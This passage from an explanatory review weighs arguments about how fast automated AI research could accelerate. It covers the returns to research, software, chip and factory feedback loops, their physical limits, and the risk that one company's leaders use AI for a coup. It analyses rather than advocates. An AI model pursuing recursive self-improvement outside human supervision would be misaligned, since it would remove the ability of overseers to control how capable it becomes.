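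Forecasts from a wider group of experts suggest that the dispute centers on such economic questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI would improve. Even Erdil and Barnett differ on how many major hurdles remain before AI is broadly capable. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an unofficial account of one of their discussions, Barnett thinks there are perhaps one or two, whereas Erdil suspects that solving those will reveal others.

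Jones and Tonetti's model is also limited as evidence about takeoff. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that the model cannot represent AI research improving AI faster than everything else, because it has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks at once. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow separately from those of other machines, and does not let researchers concentrate on the tasks that hold output back. The small gains the model forecasts for 2040 follow partly from these choices, so they cannot show that a software loop would fail.

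### Replies to Erdil and Barnett

The share of growth that came from human research may be a poor guide to a world with abundant AI researchers. One commenter in the essay's forum discussion argues that human limits hold back both research and the adoption of its results. AI researchers would not share the limits of a human scientist, who takes about 28 years to raise and educate, can think hard for only a few hours a day, and can keep only a handful of ideas in mind at once.

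Erdil and Barnett's own figures give this objection some support. They estimate that the US spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a 1% increase in labour requires about twenty times as many extra workers as a 1% increase in research staff. An AI workforce as large as the whole human one would double labour and raise output by about 52% if it did ordinary work. If all of it did research instead, the research workforce would grow to about 21 times its current size. Output would eventually rise by about 44% under their lower estimate of the effect of research, and by about 150% under their higher one. This arithmetic is rough because it applies ratios for small changes to very large ones and assumes that laboratories and equipment grow in step. But it shows that research could be the better use for a limited number of AI workers, even if labour as a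 whole contributes more to output.

Erdil and Barnett give two answers. First, most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it, so firms will tend to use AI elsewhere. This is true of much science, but an AI company that improves its own models can keep more of the benefit. Second, decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated parts of research without causing explosive progress. But by their own logic, automating some tasks should achieve little while the others remain slow, so this history doesn't establish what full automation would do. The tools have also improved since they wrote. Jones noted in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had outperformed every human on the company's two-hour coding exam.

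A second objection is that economic value is different from the speed of AI progress. Davidson warned that AI capabilities could grow explosively with little effect on output, and that a government might care more about the resulting military or technological advantage than about growth. Barnett clarified in a reply to another commenter that their main thesis is that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. This leaves open how fast AI itself could improve.

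Erdil and Barnett think a software intelligence explosion is about as likely as not if research needs only researchers, but unlikely given that it also needs experiments and data. They expect AI progress to come mainly from expanding computing infrastructure, which depends on the chip industry and its suppliers. If they are wrong about the need for more computing power, AI software could improve rapidly even if all their claims about economic value are correct.

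The third objection is that AI research could be among the first jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would save money even if the first AI workers were expensive to run. Researchers can discard bad ideas after testing them, whereas a surgeon's mistake may be irreversible. The field is lightly regulated, and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff do the work. The commenter who raised the human limits of science adds that automating ordinary jobs one at a time wastes effort that could go into creating 100,000 artificial researchers, who could then automate 100,000 tasks.

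Erdil and Barnett reply that the complete research job requires agency and coherence over long projects, and that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary office work. But companies can automate both office work and research, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that America's leading AI companies have begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. This weakens the prediction that research will be automated late, because it is happening while people still do most jobs in the wider economy. Since the automation is only partial, it does not refute the claim that the whole job requires broad abilities.

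## The case that AI software improves faster than everything else

While AI automates only part of AI research, progress still depends on the people who do the rest. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI does all of it, AI software could improve faster and faster without a single new chip. They made the case in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

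The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that earlier defences of an intelligence explosion, including Bostrom's, made assumptions about growth without enough support. Eth and Davidson look for that support in records of how fast software has improved and how much extra research each improvement took.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the point when AI can do every task in AI software research, from choosing a question to designing the experiment and testing the new system. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the hardware that trained the model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards. Eth and Davidson expect this to become many millions within a few years. They estimate that the world has perhaps hundreds of thousands of AI software researchers today, most of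 whom do not work on the most advanced systems.

The first AI researchers may be slow, however. If one of them needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the computation needed to fall quickly, because the AI researchers would work partly on reducing it.

The software loop can then begin. Efficiency improvements let a computer run more copies of the same AI, and capability improvements let each copy do things that earlier systems could not. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

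Eth and Davidson use a small example to show how these two forces compete. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two AIs need three months to write the six papers, and the resulting four AIs need four and a half months to write the 18. In this case, progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

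If the number of papers needed instead rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take two months, one and a half months, and a little over one month. If the pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up when the number of papers needed less than doubles and slows down when it more than doubles.

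Eth and Davidson accept that there is a physical limit to how good software can get on any fixed stock of hardware, and that progress must slow as software approaches it. But they see no reason for this limit to lie just above human ability, since humans were only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. They also expect that training the first AI researchers will take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training methods have a lot of room to improve.

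### A one-time speed-up and a lasting acceleration

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between two figures for language models. The computing power needed for training has halved about every eight months, and the cost of running a model of given ability has halved about every four months. They guess that replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

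The size of that one-time speed-up depends on how much research the AI workforce does compared with the people it replaces. What happens afterwards depends on r, the returns to research.

Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month, whether r is 0.7 or 3. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year's improvement in leading AI systems today from software, hardware and extra spending combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

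Even a loop that is slowing down could therefore produce a year of very fast progress when AI can already do all AI research. A freeze on new hardware would not prevent this. However, the speed-up need not be sudden, because AI that does most research tasks already lets people concentrate on the rest.

### The condition for acceleration

The usual equation for such a loop comes from Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe growth in the productivity of whole economies. If A is the level of software and R is the amount of research under way at a given moment, then:

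dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers double the speed, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

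While people do the research, software can grow at a steady rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of research must equal β times the growth rate of software. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as research, and this ratio is r:

r = λ/β

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to A. Writing R = kA, where k is another constant, gives:

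growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The following table assumes β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

| r | λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
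|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 5.6 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 6.4 months | 11.2 months | 84 months |

An r slightly above 1 does not by itself make a takeoff sudden. With r at 1.2, the first thousandfold improvement takes almost four years. All later doublings together would fit into another 45 months, so the equation breaks down after seven and a half years.

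The one-time speed-up from automation can matter more than whether the loop then accelerates. If automation increases research 30-fold and λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 5.5 times as fast, and a six-month doubling time falls to a little over one month. If the doubling time starts at one month, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take about 7 months at r = 1.2 and 14 months at r = 0.8. A loop that starts at one month and slows down therefore reaches a thousandfold improvement long before a loop that starts at six months and accelerates.

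The value of r determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down, but not, by itself, by how much. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work in their examples, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Under that assumption, when r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. If β were 0.5 and r were still 0.7, each doubling would take only 11% longer.

A feedback loop with r above 1 has occurred before. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, because more people could both farm more land and think of better ways to farm it.

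The equation also assumes that an improvement helps immediately, but training a new leading model takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, need no new training run. Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. If each later run also took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. Each generation would then improve less than it could have, so Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

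### Where the estimates of r come from

The main measurements come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. This is the same Ege Erdil who argues that broad automation matters more than research. The study compared improvements in five kinds of software with the amount of research behind them:

| Software | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
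| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges cover 90% of the probability. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints, and SAT solvers search for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Computer vision is probably the closest of the five to today's leading AI systems.

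Only the chess figure is based on detailed data. Published records of the playing strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, go back to 2013 and gave the study 255 measurements of efficiency. For research input, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests, made up of trial games, that the developers' testing platform completed each day. They found β of 0.48 and λ of 0.39, so a self-improving loop with the returns of chess software would behave much like the one in the bottom row of the earlier table.

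For each of the other four, the study had only a single average rate of improvement to compare with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. The highest of the five estimates was for SAT solvers. Erdil and colleagues derived its rate of improvement from the claim, made in one sentence of another paper's abstract, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware performance doubles every two years.

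The choice of method can also move r across the threshold. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while testing grew by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives r of about 2.4. The more careful statistical method gave 0.83. Simple division works only when both quantities have grown steadily for a long time, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it adopted a neural network.

The estimate of r also depends on which researchers are counted. In a new field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the number of people in the wider subject, so counting only specialists gives a lower r than counting everyone. Neither count includes the growth in computing power available for experiments. Erdil and colleagues warn that even their ranges leave out some of the uncertainty.

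Eth and Davidson adjust these figures. Combining better training algorithms with later refinements and methods that make a model run faster might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency measures mostly don't capture, might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for experiments, which a pure software loop would not have. They have a reason for each adjustment, but they estimate its size by judgement.

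Davidson and Houlden arrived at a value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, for a simulation of the software loop. Forethought's note cites this figure and gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop would accelerate by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses a similar value, 1.25, from the 2024 study.

The ranges include 1 because the central estimates are close to it and uncertain by a factor of two or three in each direction. A central estimate of 1.2 is weak evidence for acceleration and does not establish that the threshold has been crossed.

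AI chips have had higher returns than software. Eth and Davidson report that r for chips was about 5 between 2006 and 2022, though this may be an overestimate. The case that software improves fastest therefore depends on its much shorter cycles.

### Newer evidence on the speed of software progress

Estimates of r for language models depend on how fast their software has been improving, and the usual figure may be too low. An influential 2024 study found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of about three each year. In February 2026, Anson Ho, who led that study, argued in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the yearly factor is probably closer to ten, with an 80% range from two to fifty.

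The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found an even faster rate, 16- to 60-fold a year, for models from 2023 to 2025. This rate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls. Matching abilities can be much easier than reaching them first, because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one.

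A threefold improvement is about 1.6 doublings, and a tenfold improvement is about 3.3. If research input grew at the same pace in both cases, the higher rate would make r about twice as large. An estimate of 0.8 would become about 1.7, and the loop would accelerate. Ho puts the effect on r at several-fold.

But part of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs instead of new ideas. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gains a bigger advantage over the older LSTM design when both are trained with more computing power. Ho reports that in one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. As developers scale up, the measured efficiency of their software therefore rises even without new inventions.

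Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

That is fewer than 7 of about 14 doublings. If only the gains at small scale counted as the result of research, r would fall by more than half, which would cancel the effect of Ho's higher rate. This correction is probably too large, since a software loop could start with a lot of hardware and discover designs that work best at that scale. The experiments also used small training runs, and reaching the size of leading models required extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

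Ho thinks that much of the remaining progress comes from better training data, including data generated by other models. Improving data may not require ever larger training runs, so a loop based on data might escape this limit. Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still sees a roughly 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

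Another criticism of r is that it equates better researchers with more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, meaning research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do.

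Capability and efficiency then each have their own returns. In the paper's simulations, which drew the uncertain quantities at random many times, returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80% of draws, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. If the loop needs both, rapid gains in capability cannot fully make up for slow gains in efficiency, and Eth and Davidson's doubling of r to give credit for new capabilities may be too generous.

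### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that friction will use up more and more of the gains as the systems become more complex.

One reason is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful. Leading models have to do well on many measures. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a model lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. When he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, he saw great excitement about software that would design and tune models automatically,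 but the software never changed his job.

Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, let alone 300. Copies of the same model also tend to have similar ideas. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

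Here p is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel and n is the number of workers. If p is 95%, a hundred workers finish the job about 17 times as fast as one, and ten thousand finish it only about 20 times as fast. Lambert expects the remaining work to depend on the intuition of a few excellent researchers and on the time experiments take.

Finally, people decide who gets the computing power. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but doubts that any company would let unsupervised AI run experiments from start to finish on billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

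Some of these points challenge Eth and Davidson's starting assumption. Their loop begins only when AI can do all of AI research, including the parts that require intuition and balancing many goals. If people have to keep doing those parts, or approving every large experiment, AI never becomes the whole research workforce and the equation with R = kA does not apply. Lambert's experience with earlier tools is evidence that full automation may take longer than enthusiasts expect, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen afterward.

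The claim about complexity is different because the equation already includes it. Lambert quotes an argument, which he attributes to Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. It compares this to patents per person, which peaked in the nineteenth century. The argument is a reason to think β is above zero, and Eth and Davidson agree that it is. They ask whether the growing workforce can keep up with the rising difficulty.

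*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a paper from October 2026, can be used to calculate how much friction would stop the acceleration, although its subject is what happens when a company moves AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Losing a constant share of the workforce only delays the explosion. To prevent it, the lost share has to grow as software improves. If the useful share falls in proportion to A^(−γ), the loop stops accelerating once γ reaches 1 − 1/r.

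With the paper's central values, which imply r of about 1.4, the loss would have to reach 47% by the time software is ten times better, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times better. At r = 1.2, a 32% loss at the tenfold mark would be enough. The same calculation applies if the effort is lost to duplicated work and failed coordination. Lambert's friction is therefore a serious threat to a loop with r only a little above 1, but it has to keep growing, and he doesn't measure how fast it grows.

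Trammell (2026) has since treated the limit on parallel work more formally in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell objects that the standard equation allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to try a change, see the result, and try again.

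In Trammell's model, there is a limit to how much research can be useful at any moment, and this limit rises as people or AI develop better ways to divide and recombine the work. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion happens later. If it rises even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

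Trammell also gives reasons to expect AI researchers to coordinate better than people. They can start with the same knowledge, share code and experimental records, and join a project without years of education. Anthropic's teams of agents already let a project use more computing power at once. This weakens Lambert's point about the researcher who cannot think of 300 tasks, since agents can divide the work among themselves. However, their ideas are still too similar. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but expects future training to produce more varied AI researchers.

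*TasteVal* (2026) compares the "research taste" of AI systems, meaning their judgement about experiments, with that of human experts. It finds that the benefit of AI taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. One set of assumptions in the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, had used a figure of about 8 points. With the faster rate, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rises from 51% to 88%.

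This is the most direct evidence against Lambert's expectation that human intuition will remain the bottleneck. It depends on the trend continuing throughout the forecast and on an assumption about the parts of research taste that the test does not measure. Better taste also would not remove the limit on parallel work. Trammell proposes measuring that limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

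## The case that software, chips and factories speed up in turn

The software loop and the broad loop could both drive takeoff. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to speed up software first, then chip technology and finally chip production, with each loop still running when the next one starts. They leave open how far AI must get through this sequence before progress becomes explosive.

They distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, better software is enough by itself. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to improve chips and the processes for making them, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI and robots to build more factories as well. If a software explosion never happens, or soon runs out, the other two remain possible. The later loops can also restart the earlier ones, because new software can be written to take advantage of a new type of chip.

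### Why software comes first

Software research takes place entirely on computers. AI companies can generate the training data they need to automate it, and they have direct access to their own working methods. Quick results also give anyone who wants rapid AI progress a reason to start there. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons and adds that AI research has many clear measures of success. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, but also Davidson and Eth, so this agreement is only partly independent.

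The chip technology loop also consists of thinking work, but Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take it over later than software work. Individual specialists outside AI companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it on to apprentices. The tasks are more varied than those in software. Feedback is also harder to automate. A program can measure whether a code change makes training faster, but engineers have to process real wafers to find out whether a new etching method works.

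Chip production speeds up last because it requires physical work as well as thinking all along the supply chain, from mining to running the factory, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

A company following this order would begin with the improvements that take effect soonest, such as refining a finished model. As these ran out, it would move on to slower ones, such as new chip designs that existing factories can print, and look for ways to build factories faster. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the quickest loops would soon stall if nothing else changed, because they improve only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. One cycle of a loop can take seconds when AI redesigns the software tools around a model, months when it improves the main training, and decades when it develops a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology.

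### The chance of acceleration

Davidson and colleagues estimate how likely progress is to keep accelerating once AI does all the work in a loop:

| Loop | Chance by itself | Chance together with the earlier loops |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower.

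Progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. For software, the central estimate is about 1.2. For chips, Forethought starts from the historical figure of about 5 and reduces it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips let companies train more capable models as well as run more copies of them. It lowers the figure to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, then lowers it further by an unspecified amount because some experts believe today's chip technology is near its limits. For chip production, r is about 1 or slightly higher.

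Forethought combines the loops by adding their r values. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, and AI research effort grows by 10% a year. Software then improves by about 7% a year and chips by about 5%, so effective compute grows by about 12%. Because effective compute grows faster than research effort, and the extra computing power can support still more research, the two loops accelerate together even though each would slow down by itself.

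Because each loop adds something to the total, every case in which software accelerates alone also counts towards the 75% and the 90%. Subtraction therefore gives the chance that each stage is the one that makes the difference:

| What acceleration takes | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | 25% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 15% |
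| Progress does not accelerate even with all three | 10% |

On these numbers, there is a 40% chance that progress accelerates only with the help of hardware.

The percentages are mostly judgement, and no formula connects them to the values of r. Forethought describes its analysis as a rough research note. Chip production gets the highest probability although its r may be barely above 1, while chip technology gets 65% with an r of about 4. This makes sense if the probabilities reflect confidence in each argument, because it is easier to believe that robots could build more robots than that chips will keep improving as they did in the past.

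Forethought puts the chance that at least one loop could accelerate by itself at 75% for the first two loops and 90% for all three. If the loops were independent, its separate estimates would imply 82.5% and 96.5%. The combined figures are lower because Forethought thinks the loops would tend to fail together. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

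More recent evidence may justify a somewhat higher figure for software. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty.

The 90% for the full stack is the chance that progress would eventually accelerate, perhaps after years of building. Neither it nor the other percentages are forecasts of speed. Ord also points out that if each cycle improves AI by the same percentage, acceleration must end once cycles can get no shorter. Growth would then be exponential at a steady, though possibly very fast, rate.

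### How far each loop could go

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much each loop could raise effective compute before nearing physical limits. Their estimates are 12 or 13 orders of magnitude for software, about 6 for chip technology and about 5 for chip production. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another 9. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the arithmetic.

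Forethought estimates how much software could improve by comparing AI with the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ calculations during a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to match top experts takes 10²⁹ calculations to train, it learns five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. The brain is probably not the best possible learner, since people spend little of their time on focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought therefore allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for gains beyond the brain's efficiency, which gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

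Energy limits how far chips can improve. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ calculations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each calculation erases ten bits, the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips. The current kind of chip could improve by only about two orders of magnitude. Computers that avoid erasing information might exceed the ceiling.

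The figure for chip production also depends on energy. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. If their share rose a hundredfold and solar power on Earth increased the energy supply 3,000-fold, AI would have 300,000 times as much energy, an increase of a little over five orders of magnitude.

The energy calculation is the most reliable of the three because the sun's output is well known. The software figure depends on a guess about how far learning could surpass the brain, and that guess alone spans six orders of magnitude. Diminishing returns could also stop any of the loops long before it reaches physical limits.

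Davidson and colleagues treat each thousandfold increase in effective compute as an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, software could bring about four more such advances, chip technology two, and chip production between two and five. Software has the most room to improve and the shortest delays, but it is the loop least certain to accelerate.

### Helpful and required hardware gains

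Because factories take years to build, a takeoff that includes them sounds slower than one that relies on software. But a broad loop contains the narrow one. Suppose AI researchers can improve software at a certain rate on the computers they have, and then new chips arrive. The researchers can leave the chips in their boxes and carry on at the old rate, or they can use them and go faster. For any given level of AI, therefore:

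time with software and hardware gains ≤ time with software gains alone

The rule holds as long as hardware work does not take too much away from software research, since AI systems designing a factory are not looking for better algorithms. But a company that cared only about speed could keep them on software research.

A broad technology loop slows a takeoff only where hardware gains are required, not just helpful. Imagine a company whose computers can run 1,000 large experiments a month, while its AI researchers think of 10,000 worth running. Nine tenths of the ideas go untested, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't help. Progress depends on the supply of chips unless the researchers learn to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size. The existing computers could then test all 10,000 ideas, and new chips would be helpful but not required.

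This distinction explains why Davidson and colleagues expect a full-stack explosion to be the least sudden of the three, even though adding a loop can only make progress faster. In a footnote on the AI-technology explosion, they explain that they are comparing a world where software alone produces an explosion with one where it has failed to do so. The same reasoning applies to the full-stack explosion. Similarly, patients who need surgery usually recover more slowly than patients who need only tablets, even though the surgery speeds up their recovery.

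In one hypothetical world, software alone would bring AI to a certain level in 12 months, and new chips shorten this to 11. In another, software stalls early, and AI reaches that level only after ten years of building factories. Hardware speeds up progress in both worlds, but a takeoff that depends on factories can happen only in the second.

A large role for chips and factories is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a slow takeoff, so Erdil and Barnett's case for a slower takeoff depends on their claim that software research needs more computing power.

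Hardware gains may also be merely helpful up to one level of AI and required beyond it. Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible, and these differ mainly in where that point lies:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are not enough for acceleration. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
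- In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Progress picks up again later as AI improves and expands the hardware, at first rather slowly.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in chip-making so much that the hardware loops take over before any noticeable slowdown.

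The rapid scenario assumes that a large lead in software lets AI speed up physical work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* considers very fast progress from automated AI research "quite plausible", but questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what holds back physical technology.

### Who would hold power

A software explosion favours whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely happen in the US, which has most of the computing power and most of the leading developers. One company might pull far ahead, and they warn that its leaders could then use AI to carry out a coup.

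An AI-technology explosion would give some influence to the companies that supply chips and chip-making equipment, and so to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, construction firms and power stations, so it could favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which are willing and able to expand industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian states might have an advantage over democracies, partly because they may be able to keep savings high and so invest more.

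Suppliers have more influence when AI progress requires hardware gains. If the Dutch company ASML stopped delivering its chip-printing machines during a software explosion, the leading AI company would lose a useful input but keep making progress. The same decision could halt progress altogether if software had already stalled.

The order of the stages also affects how power is distributed. In the rapid scenario, the winner of the software stage would enter the industrial stage with far better AI than anyone else, and could use it to outbid other buyers or develop its own supply chain. A full-stack explosion would then do little to spread power. Chan and colleagues describe a similar danger between states, where a modest lead in military research could become decisive, and fear of this could tempt rivals to attack first. They also note that new capabilities might spread quickly enough to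 preserve the balance of power. Power is most likely to stay widely distributed in the gradual scenario, because nobody gains a large lead before factories become important.

### Whether there are really three stages

Each of the three loops has faster and slower parts, so the scheme could be divided into more stages. In software, changing a finished model's instructions is much faster than gathering data from physical experiments. In chip production, assembling the last parts of a factory is faster than building the machines that make its equipment.

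Davidson and colleagues do not expect the slowest parts to set the pace. They argue that AI will take over the quick parts first, and that the resulting progress should help shorten the slow ones. They also believe the slow parts contribute only a little to progress in many cases. This second argument assumes that those parts are helpful but not essential. That assumption matters because, in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, a task can account for a small share of the economy and still hold back everything else.

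Chip production is also hard to separate from the rest of the economy. More chips need more electricity, and new power stations need metals, cement and machinery. At a large enough scale, the chip production loop becomes an expansion of the whole industrial economy, which is close to what Erdil and Barnett call a general automation explosion.

Physical production might also speed up before robots can run factories by themselves. *The industrial explosion* describes an earlier phase in which AI directs human manual workers, making them nearly as productive as today's best workers, or more productive. This phase could begin sooner because it requires only better thinking. It would expand the physical economy by a moderate factor and then stop, since people can work only so efficiently.

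*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which sectors need not speed up in strict sequence. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years, though the model would stop applying before then. Other sectors can therefore contribute to explosive growth long before AI has automated most of their work.

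### Chip design may not wait its turn

Events since Davidson and colleagues published their scheme in March 2025 suggest that AI may transform chip design sooner than they assumed. In June 2026, OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models developed with the chip company Broadcom. The two companies took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the design is ready for manufacturing. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that chip design usually takes 18 to 24 months and that AI is reducing this to less than a year.

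OpenAI's own models helped shorten the work, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that how much they did so "was very surprising to us", according to the trade site All About Circuits. But OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers, so AI explains only part of the speed. The chip analysts Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the time from hiring the first team to tape-out at about 16 months, which they still consider extremely fast.

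Startups are trying to automate more of the process. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, working from a specification by two human engineers. Redwood runs on a reprogrammable chip that imitates the new design, so this is evidence of fast design but not fast manufacturing. Another startup, Ricursive Intelligence, wants AI and the hardware it runs on to improve each other. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that the company trained from scratch to power its chip design platform.

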